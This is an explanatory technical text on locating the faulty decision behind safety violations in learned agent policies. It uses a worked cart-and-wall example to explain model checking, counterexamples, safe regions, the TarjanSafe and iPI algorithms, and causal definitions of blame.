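# Fault localisation for violations in learned agent policies

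## Policies, violations and counterexamples

Fault localisation is the search for the part of a system that is responsible for a failure. In an ordinary program, this means searching through lines of code that somebody wrote. A learned agent, such as a robot controller or an assistant built on a language model, makes decisions using a function learned from data or a reward signal, and much of that function may be unreadable. When such an agent breaks a safety rule, a log or a verification tool can often supply the exact sequence of events, but we still need to find out which decision in the sequence was bad and which part of the agent produced it.

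Fault localisation is a fairly new problem for learned agents. Steinmetz and colleagues, who proposed a framework for testing learned policies in 2022, identified the problem and left it for future work. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) addresses it for safety failures.

### A cart, a wall and three rules

As an example, suppose an agent controls a cart on a straight track that ends in a wall. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here it is the pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed, a whole number from 0 to 3. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. Here the agent can raise v by 1, keep it the same, or lower it by 1, within those limits, and d then falls by the new v. If d drops below 0, the cart has crashed.

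A *policy* is the function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Suppose that training has left the cart with three rules:

- R1: if d is at least 6, accelerate.
- R2: if d is from 3 to 5, hold speed.
- R3: if d is below 3, brake.

A real learned policy would more likely be a neural network, but anyone can run three rules by hand. Starting from rest at distance 10, they produce this:

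| Step | State (d, v) | Rule that fires | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | R1 | accelerate | (9, 1) |
| 2 | (9, 1) | R1 | accelerate | (7, 2) |
| 3 | (7, 2) | R1 | accelerate | (4, 3) |
| 4 | (4, 3) | R2 | hold speed | (1, 3) |
| 5 | (1, 3) | R3 | brake | (−1, 2), crash |

A sequence of states and actions like this one is a *run*, and a recorded run is a *trace*.

Each action of the cart has exactly one result, but planning researchers usually allow several. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, write T(s, a) for the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s. On a wet track, braking at (4, 3) might lead to (2, 2) if the wheels grip and to (1, 3) if they slip; both are *non-deterministic outcomes*. The set does not include probabilities, so a policy counts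 as safe only if no combination of outcomes can bring it to a forbidden state. Schmalz and Jain express this as a value V^π(s), where π is the policy and π(s) is the action it takes in s. The value is 1 if s is forbidden; otherwise it is the largest value among the states in T(s, π(s)). A value of 0 means that π is safe when it starts from s. When the probabilities are known, the standard model is the *Markov decision process*, in which a state and an action determine a probability distribution over next states.

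The *specification* is a precise statement of what the agent must never do or must always do, and it determines which states are forbidden. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) points out that wanting a system to behave "as desired" is ambiguous until the desired behaviour is stated formally. The usual notation is temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The paper's example is an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and must visit the break room at least once. The cart's specification is "always d ≥ 0". A *violation* is an event in a run that breaks the specification, such as the crash at step 5.

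### How a model checker finds a counterexample

A model checker is a program that tests a specification against every run a model allows. To check a "never" specification, it generates all the reachable states and tests the condition at each one (Tripakis, 2019, *Verification, Reachability*).

To verify a learned policy, the checker starts at the initial state and queries the policy for its action there. It looks up the possible outcomes in the environment model, stores any new states, each with a link to the state it came from, and tests them against the specification. Then it does the same for every stored state. If it runs out of new states, the policy satisfies the specification in that model. If it reaches a forbidden state, it follows the links back to the start and returns the path as a *counterexample*. For the cart, that path is the run in the table. There are 44 non-crash states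 with d no greater than 10, and the search visits five of them.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built a tool on this principle for policies that choose their actions at random. It keeps only the states that the policy can reach and the actions to which it gives some probability, multiplies the policy's action probabilities by the environment's transition probabilities, and passes the result to the model checker Storm. The tool only queries the network, so the number of layers does not matter, but the states and actions must be discrete and the policy must have no memory. On a benchmark called Avoidance, the model had 15,625 states and nearly 900,000 transitions, took 1,325 seconds to build and check, and gave a collision probability of 0.84 within 100 steps. Checking only the policy's most probable action in each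 state can miss violations. In the game Crazy Climber, such a check gave a collision probability of 0, whereas checking the full policy gave 1.

No finite run can refute an "eventually" specification such as "the cart eventually comes within 2 of the wall", because a later step might still fulfil it. But an infinite run of a system with finitely many states must revisit a state, so the checker looks for a path that ends in a loop on which the required event never happens. The textbook chapter *Liveness and Lassos* compares this shape to a loop of rope. For example, R2 holds the cart's speed at 0 from (4, 0), so the cart stays there for ever. In a system with infinitely many states, this method can miss violations because, as Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues note, some of them do not end in a loop. A cart that covers half the remaining gap to its mark at each step never arrives and never repeats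 a state.

When a specification bounds a probability, a single run may not be enough to show a violation. Suppose that the cart's motor is weak and responds to R1's command only one time in ten, leaving the speed unchanged the other nine, and that the specification allows a crash probability of at most 1%. From (10, 0) the crash probability is 1.9%, so the policy violates the specification. But the run in the table now has a probability of only 0.1%, and no other crashing run is more likely, so no single run shows the violation. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) defines a counterexample to a probability bound as a set of runs whose combined probability exceeds the bound. For the cart with the weak motor, the smallest such set has 15 runs. *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (2016) calls a counterexample "most indicative" if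 it has the fewest runs and, among those of that size, the highest total probability.

The 15 runs differ only in how long the cart stood still at the start and in whether the motor failed once at speed 1. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples* lists these problems (huge sets, improbable members and near-duplicates) and proposes grouping similar runs. All the crashing runs of the cart fall into two groups, one passing through (4, 3) with a total probability of 1.0% and one through (3, 3) with 0.9%, which is more informative. Sometimes no finite set of runs is enough, as *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows. This would be true of the cart if the specification required a crash probability strictly below 1.9%. According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), Storm can instead return the smallest part of the model's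 description that already breaks the bound. This takes extra work because, as *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) notes, verification does not produce probabilistic counterexamples as a by-product, whereas it typically does produce single-path ones.

Many verification tools for neural networks check one decision at a time instead of searching runs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls these tools step-wise. The analyst specifies a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, such as "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. The tool then searches the region for an input that produces an unsafe output, so a counterexample is a single state. Only three of the methods in the survey's comparison analyse several steps. An agent can pass a step-wise check and still fail. For example, the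 cart's rules satisfy "never accelerate when d is below 3" in every state, but the cart still crashes.

### Spurious counterexamples

Visiting states one at a time is infeasible when they are very numerous or continuous. Checking even a single decision of a typical network is NP-hard, as Marzari and colleagues note, which means in practice that the effort can grow exponentially with the network's size. Verifiers therefore over-approximate by grouping many states into one abstract state and allowing a transition between two abstract states whenever some member of one leads to some member of the other. The abstract model includes every real run, so if it has no path to a violation, neither does the policy. Grouping also creates paths that no real run follows, and a counterexample made of such a path is *spurious*.

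A cart that starts at (5, 1) rolls through (4, 1) and (3, 1) to (2, 1), brakes, and stops safely at (2, 0). Suppose a verifier tracks which rule's distance band the cart is in but not its speed. In the band nearest the wall, it treats (2, 1) and (1, 3) as the same state. Braking from (1, 3) does lead to a crash, so the verifier reports a path from the middle band through the near band into the wall. The standard remedy is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. As *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes it, the verifier looks for a real run behind the abstract path, and if there is none, it splits abstract states until the path disappears, then searches again. For this cart, one split between speeds below 2 and speeds of 2 or more is enough.

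In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) found that an abstract path may be spurious even though every transition on it is physically possible, because the learned policy would not choose the action that the path needs. Suppose a verifier keeps the exact speed but groups distance 5 with 6 and distance 2 with 3. It will admit a path on which the cart accelerates at (5, 2) and ends in the wall, because R1 accelerates at (6, 2). But the policy applies R2 at (5, 2), which holds speed, and the cart comes to rest at d = 0. The researchers' tool catches such cases by running the policy on each state of a candidate path. At the first mismatch, it can draw a new dividing line from the difference between the two states, here (5, 2) and (6, 2). This gives d < 6, the true border between R1 and R2. In a network, the border is seldom a straight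 line in one variable, and the researchers leave its exact description to future work. Their tool was the only one in their experiments that proved policies safe, although the general-purpose checker nuXmv was sometimes better at finding unsafe paths.

The same trade-off appears when the verifier simplifies the network instead of the state space. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) merges pairs of neurons to build a smaller network. If the smaller network is safe, so is the original, but its counterexamples may be false alarms. When the property is a probability bound, the verifier can also assign the wrong probability to a real path. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) traces spurious counterexamples to abstract paths with inflated probabilities. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) had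 to handle several such sources of error together when they extended predicate abstraction for neural policies to probability bounds in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*.

Anyone who localises a fault in a spurious counterexample will blame the policy for a decision that it never made, or made in a run that cannot happen. Replaying the path with the real policy before any diagnosis takes little effort and helps prevent this error.

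### Where the violation surfaced

The cart's crashing run is not spurious, but it misleads a reader who starts from the end. The last rule to fire was R3, which makes the cart brake at (1, 3). Braking takes the cart to d = −1, while holding speed or accelerating would take it to d = −2. Braking therefore gives the mildest crash, but every available action ends in one, so rewriting R3 alone cannot save this run.

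Some published methods examine only the last decision before a violation. In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning* (2024), a model checker extracts the state-action pairs that led to violations, and a language model explains each one and proposes a different action. This works well for a cleaning robot that left a dirty room, because the robot should have cleaned and that bad decision came immediately before the violation. The paper claims only to repair actions one state before a violation. One state before the cart's crash, no action can prevent it.

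Reading the run from its start is no better, because the value V^π is 1 at (10, 0) and at every later state, since the policy crashes from all of them. Jain and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. The car turned a corner 27 steps earlier, and the policy ends in a crash from that state too, so the same test would also pick it out. They instead look for a *fault*, a decision that takes the agent out of the states from which it could still have been sure of avoiding the violation.

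The same difficulty arises with robot logs, and it is worse there because the states are camera images and nobody has an exact model. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026), a model inspects a failed attempt and marks four moments: the last state that still looks normal, an uncertain onset, the first sufficient evidence of failure, and later confirmation. For example, a closed gripper that moves away while the object stays on the table is sufficient evidence of an empty grasp, but the grasp went wrong some frames earlier, and it may be hard to say how many.

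### Four places where the blame may lie

So far we have considered only the policy as the source of the fault. That is reasonable for the cart, since none of the policy's three rules uses the speed. In practice, the same crash could originate outside the policy.

A violation may result from a badly specified reward. Jain and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent for reaching a goal and gives it a large penalty for unsafe states, as a proxy for the real trade-off between the two. If the cart's designers rewarded speed and set the penalty too low, the learned rules are the ones the reward favoured. One response is to retrain the policy without first identifying which decision was wrong. *Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, proposes a framework that splits the abstract states in which a violation occurred and retrains the policy on the finer ones, repeating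 this until verification succeeds.

The specification may also be at fault. If the "wall" is a padded dock that the cart is supposed to nudge, then "always d ≥ 0" forbids correct behaviour, and the counterexample reveals an error in the specification. The last possibility is that the environment model is wrong. Suppose the real brakes cut the speed by 2 per step, but the model cuts it by only 1. At (1, 3), the real cart would slow to speed 1, reach d = 0 and stop there. The model therefore allows a violation that the real cart would not commit. Refining the abstraction will not reveal this error, because refinement only compares the abstraction with the model.

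Identifying which of several possible causes led to a failure takes experiments. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes one method for an agent that plans with learned models of rewards and the world's dynamics. When the agent stopped short of an apple, the researchers could start the learned simulator from that state, steer it from a keyboard and watch the predicted reward. Either the reward model gave no reward for moving closer, or the dynamics model's predictions became incoherent on the way. *DiagEval* (2026) deals with agents that test software through its graphical interface, where a failed test may mean that the agent made a mistake or that the software is broken. It restarts from the earliest point at which a different continuation might still show which explanation is correct.

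From here on, we assume that the specification and the environment model are correct and consider only faults in the learned policy. We look for these faults in the trained function, although retraining may well be the way to repair them.

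## Faults as decisions that leave the safe region

A policy can be to blame for a violation only if some other policy would have avoided it. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) bases its testing framework on this idea. Earlier methods searched for environment behaviour that led to a failure, without checking whether the policy could have prevented it. The framework compares V^π(s), how well the policy π does from state s, with V\*(s), the best that any policy could do from there. If the two differ, s is a *bug*.

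The values V^π(s) and V\*(s) can measure anything a tester cares about, such as the cost of a plan. For safety, Jain and colleagues set V^π(s) to 0 if the policy π is safe from state s and to 1 if not, and V\*(s) is the smallest such value over all policies. A state is safe if V\*(s) = 0, which means some policy can avoid a violation from there whatever the environment does. The safe states make up the *safe region*, and a bug is a state in that region from which π may still cause a violation. A state from which an object may hit a car whatever the driver does is therefore not a bug.

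A bug shows only that the policy chooses a bad action in that state or a later one, so its action in the bug state itself may be good. Jain and colleagues therefore add a narrower definition, in which the pair (s, π(s)) is a *fault* if s is safe but at least one state in T(s, π(s)), the set of possible next states, is unsafe.

### The fault in the cart's run

The cart stops in the shortest distance if it brakes at every step. From speed v, it rolls a further (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 units while braking. A state is therefore safe exactly when d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. The cart needs no track at speed 0 or 1, one unit at speed 2 and three units at speed 3.

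| Step | State (d, v) | Track needed to stop | Action | V^π | V\* | Bug? | Fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | 0 | accelerate | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 2 | (9, 1) | 0 | accelerate | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 3 | (7, 2) | 1 | accelerate | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | (4, 3) | 3 | hold speed | 1 | 0 | yes | **yes** |
| 5 | (1, 3) | 3 | brake | 1 | 1 | no | no |

The first four states are bugs, because the policy crashes from each of them and a policy that always brakes would not. Only the decision at (4, 3) is a fault. The cart has four units of track there and needs three to stop, but holding speed takes it to (1, 3), where it has one unit and still needs three. If the cart had held its speed earlier, at (7, 2), the policy would have stopped it just short of the wall. The acceleration at (7, 2) is therefore a but-for cause of the crash, but it is not a fault, because the cart could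 still have stopped afterwards.

The distance between a fault and the resulting violation varies from run to run. *VESPA* (2026), a method for adapting symbolic policies that have failed verification, works backwards from the violation by a set number of steps, because recovery from the violation itself is impossible. In the table, two steps back from the crash is (4, 3), where the fault occurred. But a cart that starts at rest at distance 11 reaches (5, 3), holds speed into (2, 3), brakes to (0, 2) and crashes on the next step. Two steps back from that crash is (2, 3), where no action can prevent it. The fault was one step earlier, at (5, 3). According to the paper, the right number of steps depends on the kind of property. Computing the safe region avoids having to guess this number, but it requires a way to decide whether any given state is safe.

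### Why faults suit "never" specifications

Steinmetz and colleagues considered defining a bug locally, as a state in which the policy takes an action that no optimal policy would take. They rejected this definition because a policy can have no such bugs and still fail. In their example, action *a* leads back and forth between two states, and action *b* leads from either state to the goal. A policy that takes *a* in both states never reaches the goal, although taking *a* once is harmless because *b* is still available afterwards.

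The same problem arises with the cart that stands still forever at (4, 0). It violates "the cart eventually comes within 2 of the wall", but it could still accelerate at any later step. No single decision makes compliance impossible, so none counts as a fault.

This problem does not arise with "never" specifications. If a policy always takes an action whose outcomes are all safe, it stays in the safe region, and looping there does no harm. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues state in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* that a safe policy therefore has no faults, and that if every initial state is safe, each run that ends in a violation contains at least one fault.

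### Finding a run that ends in a violation

A verifier can supply the run to be analysed, but Jain and colleagues use *fuzzing*, which generates many runs in search of a failure and takes much less effort. The policy determines the actions, so the fuzzer can vary only the initial state and their outcomes. It picks an initial state at random and favours the outcomes that seem closest to a violation. It measures closeness to a linear condition by the gap between the two sides. It adds the gaps for conditions joined by "and" and takes the smallest for those joined by "or".

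The cart's forbidden states are those with d ≤ −1, so the gap is d + 1. When the cart brakes at (4, 3) on the wet track, the gap is 3 if the wheels grip and 2 if they slip, so the fuzzer follows the slip. When several outcomes tie, it searches further ahead until the tie breaks or it finds a forbidden state. If it runs out of states, it stops that run.

Jain and colleagues ran each of five versions of the fuzzer 1,000 times on every benchmark. The biased versions found more unsafe runs than uniform sampling in nearly every domain where the environment could produce more than one outcome. The exception was Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, where no version found any unsafe runs. Unlimited lookahead was the most effective setting and by far the slowest.

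Other comparisons with random testing also mostly favour fuzzing. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) found that fuzzers uncovered more faults than random testing in every case except the game Lunar Lander, where they did no better. It counts failing runs as faults, rather than individual decisions, so its counts are not comparable with those of Jain and colleagues. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that earlier studies used different settings, baselines and metrics, which made the methods hard to compare, so it tests five fuzzers and random testing under the same conditions in two simple control tasks and the driving simulator CARLA. It also finds that the crashes are useful for making agents more robust and for building safety monitors.

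### TarjanSafe

After an unsafe run is found, the next step needs a *test oracle*, a procedure that can confirm that a state is a bug. Steinmetz and colleagues hoped to use optimistic and pessimistic estimates of V\*, many of which exist in planning research. They proved that such estimates can confirm a bug only when the pessimistic one beats the policy, which amounts to finding a better policy. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann look for better policies in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* by comparing policies with one another in planning problems without chance outcomes.

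For safety, a better policy means a safe one, so the oracle has to find a safe policy from the state in question. Confirming a fault takes more work, because it also requires a proof that no safe policy exists from one of the outcomes. Jain and colleagues designed a search called TarjanSafe that settles both questions. Without any limit on how far the new policy may differ from the old one, it examines a state as follows:

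1. If the state is forbidden or already has the mark "unsafe", return "unsafe". If it is a goal or has the mark "safe", return "safe".
2. Otherwise, put the state on a stack of states under examination and try its actions in turn.
3. For each action, examine every possible outcome in the same way. If an outcome is already on the stack, the path has closed a loop, and the search accepts it for the time being.
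4. If any outcome is unsafe, go on to the next action. If all of them pass, accept the action and try no others.
5. If no action passes, mark the state "unsafe".
6. If an action passes, mark the state "safe" only when this verdict does not depend on another state that is still on the stack.

The last step uses Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm for finding strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another. If a state can stay safe only by looping back to an earlier state, it is safe only if the earlier state is. The search therefore classifies such a state only after it has finished with the first state it entered in the group.

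Suppose TarjanSafe examines (4, 3) and tries the actions in the order accelerate, hold, brake. At top speed, accelerating and holding both lead to (1, 3). Every action from there crashes, so the search marks (1, 3) unsafe after trying accelerate, and then rejects hold immediately. Braking leads to (2, 2). From (2, 2), accelerating crashes and holding leads to (0, 2), where every action crashes. But braking again leads to (1, 1), from which the search finds a path through (0, 1) to (0, 0), where the cart can stand still for ever. That loop contains no crash, so (0, 0) and every state on the path to it, including (4, 3), are safe.

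The procedure analyses the whole run by going through its states from last to first, keeping the marks as it goes. It finds that (1, 3) is unsafe and (4, 3) is safe, so the decision to hold speed at (4, 3) is a fault. At (7, 2), it first tries accelerating, which leads to (4, 3). Because (4, 3) is already marked safe, (7, 2) is safe too, and no further search is needed. The same happens at (9, 1) and (10, 0). The procedure continues to the start even after it finds a fault, because a run with chance outcomes can contain several. The agent cannot guarantee avoiding a violation from an unsafe state, but a lucky outcome may still return it to the safe region, and the policy may then leave that region again.

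### Limiting the number of changed decisions

Jain and colleagues also ask how far a safe policy has to depart from the learned one. A state is *r-safe* if some safe policy differs from π at most r times along any run from that state. The states (10, 0), (9, 1), (7, 2) and (4, 3) are all 1-safe. If the cart brakes once at (4, 3), its own rules then bring it to rest one unit from the wall. A repair therefore needs to change at most one decision per run from these states. The smallest sufficient r roughly measures how serious a bug is.

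The calculation charges 1 for each departure from π and r + 1 for reaching a forbidden state. If J(s) is the lowest total cost that a policy can guarantee from s, then in every state that is neither forbidden nor a goal,

J(s) = min over actions a of [ C(s, a) + max over s′ in T(s, a) of J(s′) ],

where C(s, a) is 0 if a = π(s) and 1 otherwise. Goals cost nothing. A state is r-safe exactly when J(s) ≤ r. For the cart with r = 1, a crash costs 2, so J(1, 3) = 2. At (4, 3), holding speed costs 0 + 2 and braking costs 1 + 0, so J(4, 3) = 1, which is within the limit. The equation can have several solutions, because a loop of free steps is consistent with many values. The correct solution is the smallest, and repeated updates that start from zero converge to it.

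For some bugs, no finite r is large enough. A cart that always accelerates will hit the wall unless someone overrules it at every step, forever. The limit also changes which decisions count as faults. An outcome that is not 1-safe may still be safe, so a decision can leave the 1-safe states without leaving the safe region.

### Results

The experiments covered 13 domains, including sliding-tile and block-stacking puzzles, control tasks such as balancing a pole, and a truck much like the cart. The truck can change its speed by one unit at a time and must not drive past the end of a line, but its commands to accelerate or slow down may fail. The policies were neural networks. For the new benchmarks, Jain and colleagues trained several networks and kept the best-performing one that was not safe, so that every policy had at least one fault to find.

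They first tested the algorithms on single states, up to 1,000 per benchmark instance. Almost all of these tests took a fraction of a second, and TarjanSafe was the fastest method overall. Steinmetz and colleagues had needed hours to get meaningful results when they tested whether policies reached their goals and at what cost. Their tests were slower partly because their networks typically took at least 0.2 seconds per decision, but safety is also easier to test. A search can often prove a state safe by finding a loop that avoids every forbidden state, without reaching a goal.

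Limiting the search to one change made it slower at confirming bugs, because a changed decision inside a loop counts again each time the loop repeats. The limited search also missed a considerable share of the bugs. But it was much faster at proving that a state is not 1-safe, because it had far fewer alternatives to rule out.

In the analysis of whole runs, TarjanSafe without a limit found at least one fault in 86% of the test cases, and almost always exactly one. The 86% measures how often the search finds a fault, not how accurate it is, since each fault comes with a proof, provided that the model is right. In the other 14%, either the search ran out of time or memory, or the run never entered the safe region. Running out of time or memory probably explains most of these cases, because Cascioli and colleagues report that 12 of the 13 domains have only safe initial states, and every unsafe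 run in those domains must contain a fault. The version limited to one change found several faults in a run much more often.

Because a run usually has only one fault, anyone inspecting or retraining a policy can reduce a long run to one state and one action. Finding the part of the policy that produced the action is a separate problem. In the cart example, that part was R2, which also causes faults at (3, 3) and (5, 3) when the cart starts elsewhere. Cascioli and colleagues note that any weight in a neural network may have influenced the decision, which is one reason they chose to repair policies made of decision trees.

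### Two alternatives to TarjanSafe

Schmalz and Jain showed that TarjanSafe can take exponential time. Their example has d layers of two states each, with a start state before them and an end state that leads back to the start. Each state has one action, which may lead to either state of the next layer. No state is forbidden, so every state is safe. But all the states belong to one loop, so TarjanSafe cannot mark any of them safe until it has finished with the start state, and it examines the same states again on every path. With 20 layers, it follows more than a million paths through 42 states.

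Unsafety propagation, which Schmalz and Jain call Prop-U, avoids the repetition by working outwards from the forbidden states. It marks an action unsafe if one of its outcomes is unsafe, marks a state unsafe if all its actions are, and repeats this until nothing changes. For the cart, it begins with the states in which d is negative. It then adds (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3), where every action crashes. Next it adds (2, 3), where the best action leads to (0, 2), and then it stops. Of the 44 non-crash states with d up to 10, these four are unsafe, as the formula predicts.

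Prop-U takes time proportional to the number of transitions, and Schmalz and Jain doubt that any algorithm can have a better worst case. But it was unusable on their benchmarks because it ran out of memory while listing states. A short condition such as "the truck is past the end of the line" can describe exponentially many states when there are many other variables. Binary decision diagrams, which store large sets of states compactly, did not help because they grew too large after a few rounds.

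The third algorithm, iPI, adapts policy iteration, a standard method. It builds a candidate policy from a preferred order of actions, explores the states that the candidate can reach, and marks a state unsafe when all its actions lead to unsafe states. It never expands the same state twice within one pass, which prevents the exponential repetition. One pass may not be enough, because the search may accept a state that leads back to one still being examined, and that earlier state may turn out to be unsafe. The algorithm therefore repeats the pass, keeping its marks, until it finds that the candidate is safe or the start state is unsafe. The proof for a simpler version, nPI, shows that each unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state, so there can be no more passes than states. The same bound holds for iPI.

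In the table, m is the number of state-action pairs, n the number of states, and b the largest number of outcomes of any action. P is the number of states that the smallest safe policy can reach, and F is the number of forbidden states. Θ means "proportional to", Ω "at least proportional to" and O "at most proportional to".

| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
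| TarjanSafe | Θ(P) | Ω(2^m) |
| Prop-U | Θ(F) | Θ(bm) |
| nPI and iPI | Θ(P) | O(bmn) |

The TarjanSafe entry is slightly stronger than its example supports. With d layers, m is 2d + 2, so the number of paths is 2^d = 2^(m/2 − 1), which is still exponential in m.

Schmalz and Jain compared iPI with TarjanSafe on larger versions of the earlier benchmarks, with up to 80 whole-number variables. The two performed about equally, and iPI determined whether a state was safe within a second in almost every case. They then added a version of the game Flappy Bird in which the bird circles a track with obstacles and each move may or may not carry it forward. On safe states, iPI's advantage grew exponentially with the difficulty of the problem. On unsafe states, there was no significant difference, because TarjanSafe could prove a state unsafe without enumerating every path. The exponential case therefore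 seems to be uncommon in practice, but iPI avoids it with little extra computation.

### What the definition assumes

All these algorithms need a model of the environment, and an error in the model can change which decision they identify as the fault. Suppose the real brakes take one step to engage. The cart then needs v(v + 1)/2 units to stop, which is six at speed 3. It can no longer stop in time at (4, 3), so the fault was the acceleration at (7, 2). The fault now lies with R1 instead of R2, although the run and the policy are the same.

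The definition also assumes that the agent can observe the complete state. Suppose an agent must leave a room by one of two identical doors, one of which leads to an open lift shaft. One door is always safe, so opening the other is a fault under the definition. But an agent that cannot see behind the doors cannot guarantee that it picks the safe one. It would be wrong to attribute this fault to the learned policy, since no policy with the same sensors could do better.

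Another assumption is that the worst outcome counts, however unlikely it is. Suppose that any attempt to brake on the wet track may fail and leave the speed unchanged. In the worst case every attempt fails, so a moving cart can never be sure of stopping. The safe region then contains only the states with speed 0, and the only safe policy is never to move. The fault in the run is therefore the first decision, to accelerate at (10, 0).

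Cascioli and colleagues note that reaching a goal may require some risk, as when someone crosses a road although a meteorite might strike, and that it may then make no sense to fix the fault. Their methods are meant for users who treat safety as a hard constraint. Every fault matters to these users, because any policy that respects the constraint takes a different action in the state where the fault occurs. Even if no safe policy exists from some initial states, they want the agent to stay safe wherever it can. Nobody can guarantee safe driving on an icy road, but that does not excuse running a red light. However, when some initial states have no safe policy, a policy without faults may still be unsafe. For example, a cart that starts at (1, 3) will crash without making a faulty decision.

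### Faults under a bound on failure probability

Many users would accept a small probability of failure. Cascioli and colleagues suggest that if the specification allows a failure probability of at most B, a fault is a decision after which the agent can no longer meet that bound. They leave analysing such faults to future work, but in the cart example much depends on the choice of B.

Suppose each attempt to brake on the wet track has a 10% chance of failing. The lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve is then 0 at (10, 0), practically 0 at (9, 1), 0.02% at (7, 2), 19.8% at (4, 3) and 100% at (1, 3). If B is 25%, the fault is the decision to hold speed at (4, 3), as before. If B is 1%, the fault is the acceleration at (7, 2), because even perfect braking afterwards leaves a 19.8% risk of crashing. If B is 0, the fault is the first acceleration. Which of these three decisions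 is the fault therefore depends on how much risk the specification allows.

With a probability bound, a policy can also commit a violation without any single decision being a fault. Suppose that the cart makes repeated trips, each with a 0.5% chance of a crash, and that the bound for its whole working life is 1%. Before each trip, the cart could still stay within the bound from then on by making that trip its last, so no single trip is a fault. But three trips together carry a risk of about 1.5%. If the risk already taken counts, the third trip is the fault, even though the cart was in the same state and took the same action on the first. A fault would then depend on the history of the run and could no longer be a pair of one state and one action. Steinmetz and colleagues' definition of a bug covers probability bounds, so the difficulty lies in locating the fault behind the bug.

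## Causes and degrees of responsibility

The fault in the cart's run was the decision to hold speed at (4, 3). Another way to look for the fault is to change one decision, let the cart follow its rules from there, and see whether it still crashes. This is the *but-for test*, which courts also use. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a formal version, in which an event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and X has some other value x′ under which the outcome would not have occurred. For the cart, X is the action at one step.

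| State | Action taken instead | What happens under the rules afterwards | Crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | hold or brake | stays at (10, 0), then repeats the original run | yes |
| (9, 1) | hold | (8, 1), (6, 2), (3, 3), (0, 3) | yes |
| (9, 1) | brake | (9, 0), (8, 1), (6, 2), (3, 3), (0, 3) | yes |
| (7, 2) | hold | (5, 2), (3, 2), (1, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0) | **no** |
| (7, 2) | brake | (6, 1), (4, 2), (2, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0) | **no** |
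| (4, 3) | accelerate | already at top speed, so (1, 3) as before | yes |
| (4, 3) | brake | (2, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0) | **no** |
| (1, 3) | hold or accelerate | crashes at once | yes |

The run therefore has two but-for causes, the acceleration at (7, 2) and the decision to hold speed at (4, 3), but only the second is a fault. Whether a decision is a fault depends on what the best possible policy could still have done, so faults show where this policy made the run less safe than it could have been. But-for causes depend on what this policy would actually have done next, and changing either one alone would have prevented the violation. An engineer who wants a small repair can choose between the two decisions in the table.

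A run can contain a fault without having a but-for cause, or the reverse. A cart that always accelerates passes through the same states and commits a fault at (4, 3), but its run has no but-for cause because changing any single action only delays the crash. The cart that stands still forever at (4, 0) never comes within 2 of the wall. None of its decisions is a fault, but each is a but-for cause because accelerating just once would take it through (3, 1) to (2, 1).

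The but-for test is also easy to run. It took ten replays for the cart, two for each step, and needs only a simulator, whereas finding a fault requires a proof that a state is unsafe. But "all else running as before" is hard to interpret when outcomes depend on chance. If the wheels slipped at (4, 3) in the original run, we cannot tell from the log whether they would have slipped at (5, 2), where the cart never went.

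### Redundant causes

Suppose three small networks vote on the cart's action at (4, 3), and the rules make all other decisions. All three networks vote to hold speed, and the cart crashes. If any one of them had voted to brake, the other two would have outvoted it. No single vote is therefore a cause under the but-for test, although together the votes determined the action.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that handles such cases. They apply the but-for test under a *contingency*, which is a supposed change to something else. Their definition needs a causal model, consisting of a list of variables and an equation for each that computes its value from the others. Here the variables are the three votes, the resulting action and whether the cart crashes. The state (4, 3) comes from outside the model and stays fixed. As Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and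 Blame*, present the definition, X = x is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

- **AC1:** X = x and the outcome both occurred.
- **AC2(a):** The variables split into a set Z, which contains X and the path from X to the outcome, and a set W with the rest. There are values x′ for X and w′ for W under which the outcome does not occur.
- **AC2(b):** If W keeps the values w′ but X goes back to x, the outcome occurs. It still occurs if any of the other variables in Z go back to their actual values too.
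- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller set of variables would do.

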